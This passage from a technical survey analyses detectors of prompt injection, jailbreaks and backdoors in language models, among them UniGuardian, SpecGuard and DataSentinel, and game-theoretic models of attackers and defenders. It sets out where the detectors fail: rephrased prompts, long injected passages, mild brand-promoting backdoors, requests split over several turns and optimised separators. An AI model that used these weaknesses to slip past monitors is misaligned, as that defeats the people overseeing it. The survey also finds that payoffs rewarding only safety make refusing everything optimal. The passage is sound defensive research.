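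3. The model processes each masked copy followed by the original answer. It doesn't write a new answer. UniGuardian only records the logits, the raw scores from which the model computes its token probabilities, at each position of the old one.
4. For each copy *i*, UniGuardian calculates the shift *S*ᵢ = (1/*k*) Σⱼ (σ(*L*ᵢⱼ) − σ(*L*ᵦⱼ))². Here *L*ᵢⱼ is the logit for the *j*-th answer token with the masked copy, *L*ᵦⱼ is the logit with the original prompt, and σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) squeezes each logit into the range from 0 to 1.
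5. It converts the shifts to z-scores, *z*ᵢ = (*S*ᵢ − mean) / standard deviation, using the mean and standard deviation for that one prompt. The largest z-score is the suspicion score.

By default, a prompt of *L* words gets *n* = 2*L* copies, each with *m* = *L*^0.3 words masked. For a prompt of 118 words, that means 236 copies with about four masked words each. Lin and colleagues calculate a 99.97% probability that at least one of these copies masks a given trigger word. Masking more words per copy hardly improves this probability and damages the rest of the prompt.

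Suppose there are only five copies. In the first prompt below, one mask hits something important, while in the second the shifts increase evenly:

| Shifts | Mean | Standard deviation | Suspicion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01, 0.02, 0.01, 0.02, 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.050 | 1.99 |
| 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.014 | 1.41 |

The first score is close to the maximum possible with five masks. If the largest shift is *d* above the mean, the other *n* − 1 shifts must together be *d* below it, so their squared deviations add up to at least *d*²/(*n* − 1). Adding *d*² for the largest shift and dividing by *n* gives a variance of at least *d*²/(*n* − 1), so *d* divided by the standard deviation cannot exceed √(*n* − 1). This limit is 2 for five masks and 15.3 for 236.

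Because of this limit, a fixed threshold can be too high for short prompts to reach. In one of Lin and colleagues' tests on adversarial text, the threshold with the best accuracy was 6.95. A 20-word prompt gets 40 copies by default and cannot score above 6.2, so it would never be flagged at that threshold.

The limit also conflicts with Lin and colleagues' report that some backdoored prompts scored above 4,000, which would require 16 million masked copies. Their software presumably standardises the shifts in a way the formula doesn't describe.

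Standardising also discards the absolute size of the shifts. Dividing every shift in the first row by 100 would leave the score at 1.99, although no mask would then have much effect on the answer. A clean prompt can also produce the one large shift that UniGuardian looks for. In a request to translate a paragraph into French, masking "French" may change the answer far more than masking any other word. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that masking a task-critical word can change the answer to a clean prompt. UniGuardian compares a prompt only with itself, so it lacks the clean examples that MDP used to judge how much change was normal.

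### Running the test while the model writes

UniGuardian's single-forward strategy tests the answer while generating it, which is faster than testing it afterwards. It stacks the original prompt and its *n* masked copies into one batch of *n* + 1 rows. At each step, the model computes logits for every row, and UniGuardian uses the original row to choose the next token, which it adds to all the rows. The rows therefore share the same answer, and their shifts accumulate as the answer grows.

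On a collection of injection prompts, this cut the time per prompt from 18.4 to 7.3 seconds with a 32-billion-parameter backend model, and from 43.2 to 15.1 seconds with a 70-billion-parameter one. Meta's small Prompt Guard classifier took 1.9 seconds. The strategy saves time by processing rows in parallel, but it doesn't reduce the amount of computation. If the hardware can process 64 rows at once, the 237 rows for a 118-word prompt still need four rounds per token.

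The suspicion score can't be completed until the model finishes its answer. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026), a paper on detecting injections from a model's internal activity, notes that a score based on response tokens supports only monitoring or delayed intervention. To block an attack, an operator has to hold back the answer, or the agent's tool call, until the test finishes. Streaming output, which Lin and colleagues advertise as a benefit of their strategy, would show the user the text before then.

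### Proposition 1

The mathematical argument for UniGuardian became weaker between versions. In the first version, from February 2025, Lin and colleagues stated that removing any word of a trigger makes the prompt clean again and sharply raises the loss on the attacker's answer. That can't hold in general, since an injected sentence usually works just as well without an "a" or "the".

The current Proposition 1 concerns a fixed attacker's answer and two masks of equal size. Mask *S*ₜ includes at least one trigger word and mask *S*ₓ includes none. The loss ℒ is the average of −log *p* over the tokens of the attacker's answer. Under two conditions, for some γ > 0,

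ℒ(*S*ₜ) ≥ ℒ(*S*ₓ) + γ.

One condition is smoothness: the gradient of the loss must not change faster than a constant *H* allows as the logits move. The other, which Lin and colleagues call directional sensitivity, is

⟨∇*F*, Δₜ − Δₓ⟩ ≥ γ + (*H*/2)(‖Δₜ‖² + ‖Δₓ‖²),

where *F* is the loss as a function of the logits, ∇*F* is its gradient at the unmasked prompt, and Δₜ and Δₓ are the changes in the logits that the two masks cause. To a first approximation, masking the trigger must raise the loss more than masking other words does, by a margin larger than the error of the approximation.

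In the proof, approximating the loss by a straight line gives an error of at most (*H*/2)‖Δ‖² for each mask. Subtracting one approximation from the other and allowing for both errors leaves a difference of at least γ. But the second condition assumes almost everything that the proposition concludes. Whether real triggers satisfy it is an empirical question, and Lin and colleagues state that a successful attack doesn't imply it.

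The proposition does not guarantee that the detector works, either. It does not cover clean prompts, for which Lin and colleagues offer only an intuition that small masks have similar effects. It also concerns the loss on the attacker's answer, whereas UniGuardian measures squared shifts in either direction along whatever answer the model gave, then standardises them.

### Results by kind of attack

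Lin and colleagues tested four backend models: Phi 3.5 (3 billion parameters), Llama 3.1 (8 billion and 70 billion), and Qwen2.5 (32 billion). For the injection tests, they used two public collections of injections and jailbreaks, plus three ordinary datasets in which they appended one fixed instruction to half the prompts. To create backdoors, they fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on data in which 5% of the examples contained a trigger and a refusal. They report auROC (called ROC-AUC in earlier sections) and auPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. Random guessing scores about 0.5 on both when half the prompts are attacks.

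| Attack | auROC | auPRC |
|---|---|---|
| Injections and jailbreaks, five datasets | 0.75–0.90 | 0.71–0.88 |
| Backdoor with a nonsense string | 0.94–1.00 | 0.96–1.00 |
| Backdoor with a short sentence | 0.96–1.00 | 0.97–1.00 |
| Adversarial hashtags and smileys | 0.75–0.81 | 0.71–0.80 |
| Human-written jailbreaks (HarmBench) | 0.96–0.99 | 0.93–0.99 |

UniGuardian is clearly better at finding backdoors than injections, and the scoring method suggests a reason. In a prompt of 118 words with four masked in each copy, a one-word trigger is masked in about 3% of the copies. If those copies all have the same large shift and the others have none, the suspicion score is about 5.3. If the trigger is instead an injected passage of 20 words, and masking any one of them stops the attack, about 53% of the copies have a large shift, so they no longer stand out and the score falls to 0.94. Real injections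 will score higher than this because a few words usually matter most, but a long instruction can still raise the average enough to keep its score low.

Another experiment fits this explanation. Lin and colleagues injected a rule telling the model to refuse any maths question that contained a certain nonsense string, so a single word decided the outcome, as in a backdoor. UniGuardian masked each word once and reached an auROC of 0.93 with the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.96 with the 70-billion-parameter one. ONION matched it on the smaller model but reached only 0.83 on the larger.

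The results on HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests, are harder to explain. Its human-written jailbreaks are fluent and have no obvious trigger word, yet UniGuardian detected them much better than those in the other jailbreak collection, where its auROC was 0.83 to 0.87. Lin and colleagues don't identify the clean prompts in the HarmBench comparison. If those were shorter than the jailbreaks, length could explain part of the separation, because a longer prompt gets more masks, more chances of an extreme shift and a higher limit on its score.

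Lin and colleagues compared UniGuardian with nine other detectors, including Prompt Guard, ONION, general content filters and a language model asked for a verdict. They write that UniGuardian was consistently the best on injections, but another detector had a higher auROC in three of 20 combinations of dataset and model. In two of those three, it was SmoothLLM, which alters the prompt at random and looks for phrases such as apologies in the answers. The appended instruction asked for a letter of apology, which gave SmoothLLM an unusual advantage.

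Many of the other detectors scored close to 0.50, including Prompt Guard, which had scored far higher on Meta's own benchmark. Part of the gap may come from the scoring. When a detector gives only yes-or-no verdicts, auROC is the average of its recall and the share of clean inputs it passes. A score of 0.50 may then reflect a badly chosen threshold, and the detector's underlying scores could still rank attacks above clean prompts.

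Lin and colleagues do not report recall at a low false positive rate (FPR). If the scores of attacks and clean prompts both followed bell curves of equal width, an auROC of 0.80 would mean a recall of about 13% at a 1% FPR, and an auROC of 0.99 would mean about 83%. By this rough estimate, the backdoor results could be useful in practice, but the injection results could not.

### Attacks outside its reach

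UniGuardian needs the backend model's logits for every masked copy, so customers whose service returns only text cannot use it, just as they cannot use AlignSentinel.

It also detects only attacks that have taken effect. Lin and colleagues had a larger model judge whether each attack had worked, and they removed the failures before computing results. This suits the method, since an injection that the model ignores leaves no change in behaviour to measure. But the error rates of text classifiers usually include failed attacks, so the figures aren't comparable. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* avoids the problem by scoring detectors separately on successful and unsuccessful injections. Failed attempts also matter to an operator, because they reveal that someone is attacking and a model that samples its answers at random may follow the same instruction next time.

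A backdoor that either of two strings can activate poses another difficulty, because masking one leaves the other in place. Lin and colleagues built such a backdoor and put both strings in a third of the triggered prompts, and UniGuardian's auROC was still 0.98 or more. If UniGuardian had been guessing on the prompts with both strings, its auROC could not have exceeded about 0.83, so it must have detected most of them. Copies that mask both strings are too rare to explain this. In a 118-word prompt, there is only about a 19% chance that any of the 236 copies masks both. Masking one string probably weakens the model's preference for the attacker's answer without changing the answer, and standardising makes even a small shift visible if other words matter less. Lin and colleagues did not test detection with three or more strings, because adding them cut the model's accuracy on maths problems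 from about 68% to below 56%.

Rewriting the whole prompt removes any local trigger. UniGuardian's auROC was 0.67 when another model rephrased harmful requests to get past detection. Lin and colleagues say that complete changes of style are outside the method's scope.

A backdoor's effect can also be too mild to notice. Wen and colleagues trained a backdoor that promotes a chosen brand in conversations about technology. They tested it with their own detector, SpecGuard, which uses a common technique for speeding up generation, in which a small draft model proposes tokens and the main model accepts or rejects them. If the draft model has no backdoor, a triggered main model rejects more of its proposals. SpecGuard adds almost no computation. Its AUC was 0.93 to 0.97 on four backdoors with fixed responses, but 0.57 on the brand promotion, where ONION's was 0.51. UniGuardian was not part of that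 comparison, but it also depends on the trigger markedly changing the answer.

Later detectors remove larger units than words. To protect agents, *CausalArmor* (2026) removes one span of context at a time, such as a tool's output, and measures how the agent's output changes. It treats an untrusted span as a sign of injection if the span affects the output more than the user's request does. This method handles the 20-word passage better than random masking because it removes the whole injection at once. It also gives the detector information about where each span came from.

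*AVERT* (2026) applies a related test to instructions hidden in images. It removes suspect directions from the model's internal activity and measures how much the answer's probability falls, averaged over the three tokens with the largest drops. It then replaces the user's question with unrelated ones and checks whether the answer remains likely. An injected answer should depend on the suspect directions but very little on the question. *AVERT* therefore combines UniGuardian's test for sensitivity with STRIP's 2019 test for stability.

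## Game theory of attackers and detectors

Recall measures how well a detector catches the attacks in one fixed collection. An attacker who learns which attacks the detector misses will use only those. Game theory is the mathematics of situations like this, where each side's best choice depends on the other's. A developer can use it to calculate a detector's minimum recall against any attack, provided that the game includes the attacks people really use.

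A game consists of players, strategies and payoffs. Here the players are a defender, whose strategy is a rule that gives a verdict for every possible input, and an attacker, whose strategy is a choice of what to send. A payoff is the number each player tries to maximize. In a zero-sum game the payoffs always add to zero, so one player's gain is the other's loss. A contest over recall alone is zero-sum, but it stops being zero-sum if false alarms count, because flagging a harmless email lowers the defender's payoff without raising the attacker's.

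### Choosing between two detectors

Suppose the defender can run either of two detectors with the same false positive rate, and the attacker can use either of two types of attack. The detectors catch these shares of the attacks:

| | Type 1 | Type 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 90% | 40% |
| Detector B | 30% | 80% |

A defender who always runs A is guaranteed to catch only 40% of attacks, because the attacker will switch to type 2. Always running B guarantees 30%. If the attacker had to choose first and the defender could see the choice, the attacker would do best with type 2, and the defender would run B and catch 80%.

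Both players can do better with a mixed strategy, which chooses at random among fixed choices, called pure strategies, with set probabilities. If the defender runs A with probability *q* and B otherwise, the expected recall is (30 + 60*q*)% on type 1 and (80 − 40*q*)% on type 2. Both are 60% at *q* = 1/2. At any other *q*, recall is below 60% on one type, and the attacker would use that type. The attacker can also hold the defender to 60% by using type 1 in 40% of attacks and type 2 in the rest. A then catches 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 40% = 60% of attacks, and B catches 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 80% = 60%.

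It is no coincidence that the two guarantees meet. The minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, states that this happens in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many pure strategies. If β is the defender's mixed strategy, α the attacker's and *U* the defender's expected payoff, then

max_β min_α *U*(α, β) = min_α max_β *U*(α, β).

The common figure, here 60%, is the value of the game. The two mixed strategies also form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player gains by changing strategy alone. No pair of pure strategies is an equilibrium in this game, because one player could always gain by switching.

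Mixing helps only because A and B have different weaknesses. A single classifier that caught 65% of each type, at the same false positive rate, would beat the mixture. Running both A and B on every input and flagging whatever either one flags might also beat it. This would catch at least 90% of type 1 and 80% of type 2, but it could double the false positive rate.

The 60% guarantee also requires that the attacker can't tell which detector is running. An attacker who could tell would use type 2 against A and type 1 against B, and average recall would fall to 35%, which is worse than always running A. If the defender draws a detector only once a day, the attacker may be able to identify it with a few test messages and choose attacks accordingly for the rest of the day.

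If the defender draws a new detector for every request, a text that only one detector catches gets through half the time, so an attacker who keeps resubmitting it will eventually succeed. In the long run, the mixture stops only the texts that both detectors catch, which is at most 30% of type 1. A deterministic classifier always classifies the same text the same way, so resubmitting a blocked text doesn't help, though rewording it might. If each new wording had an independent 35% chance of getting past the 65% classifier, an attacker with five attempts would succeed at least once 88% of the time.

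### Who commits first

In a Stackelberg game, one player commits to a choice and the other sees it before replying. This often fits detection better than simultaneous play, because attackers can download an open detector or probe a closed one. The defender moves first because the developer sets the detection rule before the attack arrives, even though the detector gives its verdict afterward. In the example, a defender who must publicly commit to one detector gets 40%. A defender who publishes the odds of using each detector but hides each draw still gets 60%, because that result is guaranteed even against the attacker's best reply.

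*Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (2026) applies this order of play to computer networks. The defender chooses which machines to protect, aiming to minimise the attacker's best chance of reaching the target undetected. The attacker sees the choice and plans a route, and is always detected if it crosses a protected machine. *Game-Theoretic Multi-Agent Control for Robust Contextual Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) describes prompt injection as a repeated Stackelberg game, in which a controller commits to a policy for trusting context and the attacker responds over many turns. DataSentinel's developers trained their detector against an attacker that optimises its injections in response to the detector.

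### Randomised thresholds

Counting only recall would make flagging everything the best strategy. Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, therefore include the cost of false alarms. In their game, an input comes from an attacker with probability *p* and otherwise from an ordinary user, whose behaviour follows a distribution that both players know. The attacker chooses an attack *v* worth *R*(*v*), and the defender simultaneously chooses a classifier *c*. If *c* flags *v*, the attacker keeps the reward but pays a detection cost *c*_d. With *c*_fa as the cost of a false alarm, the payoffs are

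*U*_A = *R*(*v*) − *c*_d if *c* flags *v*, and *R*(*v*) otherwise;

*U*_D = −*U*_A − ((1 − *p*)/*p*) × *c*_fa × FPR(*c*).

The false-alarm term makes the game non-zero-sum. But the attacker cannot affect that term, so adding it to the attacker's payoff would not change which attack is best against any given defence. The game therefore has the same equilibria as the zero-sum version, and the defender's equilibrium strategy also gives the defender the best guaranteed payoff.

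Dritsoula and colleagues prove that the defender needs only classifiers that flag an input when its reward to an attacker reaches a threshold. With *n* possible attacks, this cuts the number of classifiers to consider from 2ⁿ to *n* + 1. In most cases the defender must choose the threshold at random. Apart from special cases at the ends of the range, the probability of setting it at reward *r*ᵢ is (*r*ᵢ − *r*ᵢ₋₁)/*c*_d, and the attacker uses each attack in proportion to how often ordinary users do the same thing.

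Suppose one input in five is an attack, *c*_d is 10, *c*_fa is 5, and there are three possible attacks. Their formulas give this equilibrium:

| Reward to the attacker | Share of ordinary users who behave this way | Share of attacks | Chance of a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70% | 40% | 0% |
| 5 | 20% | 40% | 30% |
| 9 | 10% | 20% | 70% |

The defender produces these chances by setting the threshold at 5 with probability 0.3, setting it at 9 with probability 0.4, and flagging nothing the rest of the time. Every attack then gives the attacker an expected payoff of 2, since 5 − 0.3 × 10 and 9 − 0.7 × 10 both equal 2. The defender's expected loss is 4.6 per attack, compared with 7 under the best fixed threshold once the attacker knows it, and 9 with no detector.

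This defence catches only 26% of attacks and flags 13% of ordinary inputs. The benefit of detection exactly offsets the harm from false alarms, so the whole improvement from 9 to 4.6 comes from pushing the attacker towards less rewarding attacks. A test on a fixed set of attacks would not show that improvement.

The result is hard to apply to prompt injection mainly because it assumes that a detected attacker keeps the reward. Dritsoula and colleagues give spam filtering as a case that doesn't fit, because a spammer gains nothing from a message the filter hides. A detector that blocks injections before the model reads them doesn't fit either. The game better describes a monitor that reviews an agent's actions after the damage is done and then bans the attacker. Even then, the defender would have to estimate what each text is worth to an attacker. Dritsoula and colleagues illustrate the theory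 with numerical simulations, not real attacks.

### When the defender does not know who is malicious

In a Bayesian game, players have private information, such as whether a user is malicious, and form beliefs about what they can't see. *Joint Optimization of Prompt Security and System Performance in Edge-Cloud LLM Systems* (Huang, Meng and Jia, 2025) uses one to decide which prompts to scan. In the paper's system, small servers near the users run a detector and forward prompts to a language model in the cloud.

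In each round, chance determines which users are malicious, the users choose a server, and the server's owner chooses which of the waiting prompts to scan. Benign users want a short wait, while malicious users want to consume as much computing power as possible. The owner minimises a weighted sum of waiting time and computing. The owner also uses Bayes' rule to update the estimated probability that each prompt is malicious, based on earlier verdicts and the prompt's similarity to stored examples. If the owner thinks a prompt has a 10% chance of being malicious, and then sees evidence eight times as likely to come from a malicious prompt as from a benign one, the estimate rises to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.9), or 47%. The owner keeps adding prompts to the scanning list until the next one would add too much waiting time and computing.

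Huang and colleagues state that the game has equilibria in both pure and mixed strategies. The mixed equilibrium follows from Nash's theorem that every finite game has one. Their argument for a pure equilibrium fails because it treats a finite set of actions as convex, as if every blend of two actions were also an available action. The game with detectors A and B has no pure equilibrium, even though it also has finitely many actions and payoffs that are linear in the odds.

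The test used three edge servers and one cloud server, with 20 simulated users, four of them malicious. Compared with no scanning, benign users' waiting time per token fell by 16.24%, GPU memory use by 17.7% and GPU utilisation by 17.87%. The detector was a ready-made classifier whose recall ranged from 84% to 97% on three datasets, and the game did not improve it. No player's payoff depends on whether an injection succeeds against the model. The results therefore show how scanning affects waiting time and GPU use, rather than how many injections it catches.

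### Jailbreaks as a conversation

*Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (Han and Zhu, 2025) models a jailbreak attempt as a game over several turns. After an opening prompt, the defender leads each round by accepting, rejecting or redirecting the request, and the attacker sees the reply before writing the next prompt. A jailbreak is worth +1 to the attacker and −1 to the defender, and any other outcome is worth 0 to both.

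The standard way to solve such a game is backward induction, which starts from the final outcomes and works back, choosing the best action at each point. This shows why a reply that looks safe can be a mistake. Redirecting a harmful request to a milder topic avoids an immediate jailbreak, but it may give the attacker material for a more successful follow-up, whereas rejecting the request would have ended the attempt. With these payoffs, however, the defender loses nothing by rejecting a harmless user, so rejecting every prompt is optimal.

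Han and Zhu can't enumerate all possible conversations, so they replace the full equilibrium with a local one. It holds at a blocked prompt if the average success rate of nearby prompts is at most a small number ε. This is weaker than an ordinary equilibrium, which would require that no single change of prompt helps the attacker. With ε = 0.05, one nearby prompt in twenty could be a jailbreak, so an attacker who keeps trying could still succeed.

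Their defence, the Purple Agent, simulates an attacker's search and remembers prompts that caused a jailbreak, either in simulation or in the real conversation. It blocks any new prompt whose embedding is close to a remembered one. On DeepSeek-V3, with 200 rounds of the stronger search, the average number of successful jailbreaks fell from 79.0 to 39.4. At 100 rounds, it fell from 46.4 to 17.7 on DeepSeek-V3, but only from 33.8 to 27.2 on Llama-3.1-70B. The attacks came from the same search method that the defence simulates, so an attacker using another method might do better. Han and Zhu infer that the blocking is precise because it seldom intervened, but they don't report a test on harmless prompts.

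### Theorems about safe answers

Two groups have proved that a model at equilibrium would give safe answers to every prompt. Both proofs concern harmful answers from a chatbot, not the detection of injected instructions, but they are the clearest examples of the guarantee developers hope to get from a game.

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang et al., 2026) introduces Self-RedTeam, in which one model plays both attacker and defender. The attacker writes a prompt, the defender answers, and a reward model scores the exchange at −1 if the answer is unsafe and between 0 and 1 if it is safe. The defender maximises the score and the attacker minimises it. A theorem in the paper states that at a Nash equilibrium the defender's answer to any prompt scores at least 0.

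The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the equilibrium defender gave an unsafe answer to some prompt. The attacker could always send that prompt and hold the score to −1, so the equilibrium score would be at most −1. But the defender could score at least 0 by refusing everything, so it would gain by switching, which is impossible at an equilibrium.

If the defender's answers are random, this argument covers only their average score. A defender whose safe answers all scored +1 could answer a prompt unsafely half the time and still average 0. *MAGIC* (Wen, He et al., 2026) avoids this problem by treating the game as sequential. It uses a subgame-perfect equilibrium, which requires the defender to give a best reply to every possible prompt, including those the attacker would never send. If each prompt has some refusal or fallback that scores at least 0, then every answer the defender might give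 in equilibrium scores at least 0.

The proof works one prompt at a time. A best reply can put probability only on the highest-scoring answers, because moving probability from a worse answer to a better one would raise the average score. The highest score is at least that of the refusal, so it can't be negative. This argument doesn't involve the attacker. In effect, the theorem is that a model that always chose the highest-scoring answer would never choose one that scored below a refusal. The hard part is training a model to do that on prompts it has never seen.

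### From an equilibrium to a trained model

Proving that an equilibrium exists, or that it would be safe, doesn't show how to reach it. Liu, Jiang and colleagues state that their theorem doesn't guarantee convergence. Wen, He and colleagues call the exact equilibrium generally intractable for language models, and approximate it by training the defender and then the attacker, freezing the other each time.

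Such alternation can cycle. Suppose the players in the example with detectors A and B take turns choosing their best reply. The attacker responds to A with type 2, the defender switches to B, the attacker switches to type 1, and the defender returns to A. Recall cycles through 40%, 80%, 30% and 90% without settling at 60%. Training changes a neural network in smaller steps, which may dampen the cycle, but neither theorem guarantees it. Whether training settles is also a question for detectors such as DuoGuard (2025), a safety classifier trained together with an attack generator.

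Getting close to an equilibrium would still be useful. Suppose neither player in the Self-RedTeam game could gain more than ε by changing strategy. The defender's average score would then be at least −ε, since refusing everything earns at least 0. The attacker could lower that score by at most another ε by choosing the worst prompt, so the average score on every prompt would be at least −2ε. But to measure ε, a developer would have to find the best possible attack on the finished model. When the attacker stops improving during training, there may still be better attacks that it failed to find.

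Tests on outside attacks suggest that neither Self-RedTeam nor MAGIC is near an equilibrium of a game that includes such attacks. During Self-RedTeam's training, the share of the defender's answers that were harmless settled near 100%. But the trained 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model still gave harmful answers to 37.2% of adversarial prompts from WildJailbreak, down from 74.2%. MAGIC reduced the attack success rate against a 7-billion-parameter model from 36.5% to 2.3% on one set of adversarial prompts. Against X-Teaming, an automated attacker that works over several turns and can try ten strategies per request, the rate fell only from 94.9% to 85.4%.

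### Errors in the reward model and missing attacks

"Safe" in these theorems means that the reward model gives a score of at least 0. If it wrongly scores a harmful answer as safe, the defender can give that answer at equilibrium. Training is unlikely to reveal the error, because the attacker's reward comes from the same score, so it isn't rewarded for eliciting harmful answers that the reward model scores as safe. Self-RedTeam's safety gains held up when other judges scored the results, so they are not just an artefact of one reward model, but this doesn't show that the judges are right about every answer.

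For injections, the reward model would also need information about where each instruction came from, just as a text classifier does.

Safety at equilibrium doesn't imply usefulness either. In *Reflections and Fragments*, La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues (2026) show that refusing every request is an optimal strategy in a game that rewards only safety. The equivalent for a detector is to flag everything. They propose first requiring zero failures, then maximising worst-case helpfulness on benign requests. Self-RedTeam and MAGIC address the problem during training by penalising refusals of harmless prompts, but the safety theorems don't establish how often the model will help.

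The guarantees also cover only the attacks and detectors that the game allows. *MEMSAD* (2026), a paper on poisoned agent memories, proves that a Stackelberg equilibrium exists when the defender may use only detectors with a threshold in a fixed range, so a much better detector of another kind may exist. Leaving out attacks is more dangerous, because a real attacker can still use them. The Self-RedTeam theorem covers only single prompts, so it doesn't apply to an attacker who splits a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces over several turns.

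La Malfa and colleagues prove that such attacks can make the guarantee impossible. Suppose answering the same piece is useful in one conversation but completes a harmful request in another. A defender who sees only the current prompt must refuse it in both cases to be certain of preventing harm, and so gives no help in the benign one. Remembering a fixed number of recent prompts doesn't solve the problem in general, because the crucial piece may have come earlier. Detectors that keep no memory between requests have the same limitation.

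*CoER* (2026) defines a game closer to indirect injection. The attacker controls text at certain points in an agent's tool outputs and can adapt later injections to what the agent visibly did after earlier ones. The attacker can't see the agent's private instructions or reasoning, and neither player sees the full state of the game. The agent must finish the user's task without being compromised, so it can no longer win by refusing everything.

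## DataSentinel: training a detector against an optimising attacker

DataSentinel, which Liu and colleagues presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in May 2025, applies the minimax idea to training a detector. The detector is a modified version of an older test called known-answer detection. Liu and colleagues alternated between improving an attack and retraining the detector to catch it, hoping that the detector would also catch attacks not used in training.

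### Known-answer detection

Yohei Nakajima suggested the test in a social media post in 2022, and several of DataSentinel's developers later formalised it. The defender generates a random string, called the secret key, and asks a language model to repeat the key once while ignoring the suspect text that follows. The text passes if the model's answer contains the key. Otherwise, the detector flags the text, because the model has probably followed an instruction in it instead.

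The model that takes this test is the detection model, which need not be the backend model. If *g* is the detection model, *d* the instruction to repeat the key, *k* the key and *x* the suspect text, the rule is:

*x* is contaminated if *k* ∉ *g*(*d*, *x*), and clean otherwise.

In an example from Liu and colleagues, the detection model returns the key when the text is a sentence from a film review. When a request to judge the mood of another review follows the same sentence, the model outputs "negative" instead of the key.

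The test needs no list of suspicious phrases, since anything that distracts the model from its small task raises an alarm. It also has no threshold to adjust, because the key is either in the answer or not. An operator who finds the false positive rate (FPR) too high therefore can't lower it by accepting more missed attacks.

The instruction tells the model to ignore the text, but the test detects an attack only when the model fails to do so. The test therefore misses any injection the model ignores, and it raises a false alarm whenever clean text distracts the model.

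### Making the detection model easier to inject

Most developers want models that resist injections, but such models are nearly useless for known-answer detection. Liu and colleagues tested two models trained to ignore instructions in data, one with a method called StruQ and the other with SecAlign. Each model served as both detector and backend. The target task was to detect hate speech, and an optimising algorithm wrote the injections. Known-answer detection missed 99% of the contaminated texts with the StruQ model and 95% with the SecAlign model.

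These misses matter because a model that ignores an injection during the test may still follow it in the application. Whether it follows the injection depends partly on the instruction that comes before the text, and the test and the application use different ones. The StruQ model carried out the injected task for 5% of the missed texts, and the SecAlign model for 4%. The models also got worse at their intended work. On hate detection, the StruQ model's score fell from 0.65 to 0.45, and the SecAlign model's from 0.70 to 0.50.

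For DataSentinel, Liu and colleagues instead fine-tuned the detection model to be more susceptible to injection, so that it would omit the key from its answer whenever a text contained an instruction. This susceptibility does no direct damage, because the model has no other use and the detector discards its answer after checking it for the key.

Besides making the model susceptible to injection, the training has to reward it for returning the key when the text is clean. A model that never returned the key would catch every attack but also flag every clean text.

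### The objective

Liu and colleagues use the loss ℓ to measure how far a model is from giving a desired answer. Here, ℓ is the sum of −log *p* over the answer's tokens.

The simulated attacker replaces a clean text *x* with a contaminated text *x*′, chosen to maximise

−ℓ(*k*, *g*(*d*, *x*′)) − α ℓ(*y*′, *f*(*s*, *x*′)).

The first term is high when the detection model returns the key, meaning the attack escapes detection. The second term is high when the backend model *f*, given the developer's instruction *s*, outputs *y*′, the answer the attacker wants. Without this term, the attacker could score well by sending harmless text. The weight α balances the two goals.

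The defender adjusts the detection model *g* to minimise

−avg ℓ(*k*, *g*(*d*, *x*′)) + β avg ℓ(*k*, *g*(*d*, *x*)).

The first average runs over contaminated texts, and minimising its negative makes the key unlikely to come back. The other runs over clean texts and makes the key likely to come back, with a weight of β. Combining the two players' aims gives the minimax objective:

min_*g* { avg max_*x*′ [ −ℓ(*k*, *g*(*d*, *x*′)) − α ℓ(*y*′, *f*(*s*, *x*′)) ] + β avg ℓ(*k*, *g*(*d*, *x*)) }.

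Both players can use the same formula because each added term is beyond one player's control. The detector cannot affect what the backend model does with *x*′, and the attacker cannot affect clean texts. Similarly, the attacker in Dritsoula and colleagues' game could not affect the cost of false alarms.

The objective puts no limit on the reward for making the key less likely on contaminated texts, so a model that flags most clean texts can still score well. Suppose the model returns the key with probability 0.01 after a contaminated text and 0.9 after a clean one. With β = 1 and the backend term left out, the objective is log 0.01 − log 0.9, or about −4.5, where lower is better. A model with probabilities of 0.0001 and 0.1 scores about −6.9, although it flags nine in ten clean texts and catches only 1% more attacks. Training did not produce such a model, presumably because a model that can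 tell the two kinds of text apart doesn't have to trade one error for the other. But the objective doesn't guarantee the low FPR found in the experiment.

Liu and colleagues set both weights to 1 and found few errors over a broad range of values. Their description of β appears reversed. They write that a very small β increases missed attacks and a very large one increases false alarms, but β is the weight on clean texts, so the formula implies the opposite.

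### How the training alternates

Liu and colleagues started with 500 short news texts from a collection called Gigaword, each with an instruction to summarise it. Solving the attacker's problem in full would mean a separate search for every pairing of a target task with an injected task, or almost 250,000 searches each time the detector changed. They simplified it as follows:

1. Draw one of the 500 tasks at random as the injected task. The other 499 become target tasks.
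2. Freeze the detector and improve the attack. Every contaminated text consists of a clean text, a separator, and the injected task. Only the separator, a short string of tokens, can change, and all 499 texts share it. A search guided by gradients adjusts it for 10 steps, using eight texts at each step.
3. Freeze the attack and update the detector for 500 steps, using two contaminated and two clean texts at each step.
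4. Return to step 1, keeping the separator as a starting point, until three rounds are complete.

The whole process took about three hours on one graphics processor, which Liu and colleagues priced at $0.90.

The simulated attacker in this procedure is far weaker than the one in the objective. It gets 30 steps in total, against 1,500 for the detector. The detector trains on three injected tasks, all with the same instruction to write a short summary, whereas a real attacker can choose any task and rewrite the whole text. The simulated attacker is stronger than a real one in one respect, because it knows the secret key when it optimises the separator.

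The paper is inconsistent about how many steps the attacker should search. The default, used for the main results, is 10 steps per round. But Liu and colleagues write that when they varied this number, both kinds of error were high when it was too small and consistently low when it exceeded 100. One of these figures may be a misprint. If 10 is right, the separators may have been little better than the random tokens the search started from, and the detector learned from them anyway. If the real number was above 100, the detector trained against a stronger attacker.

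Error rates fell with more rounds and levelled off after two. That is a practical reason to stop at three, but it doesn't show that the game had reached equilibrium. Liu and colleagues measured those errors on existing attacks, and at equilibrium, no new attack would do better.

### Results on seven language tasks

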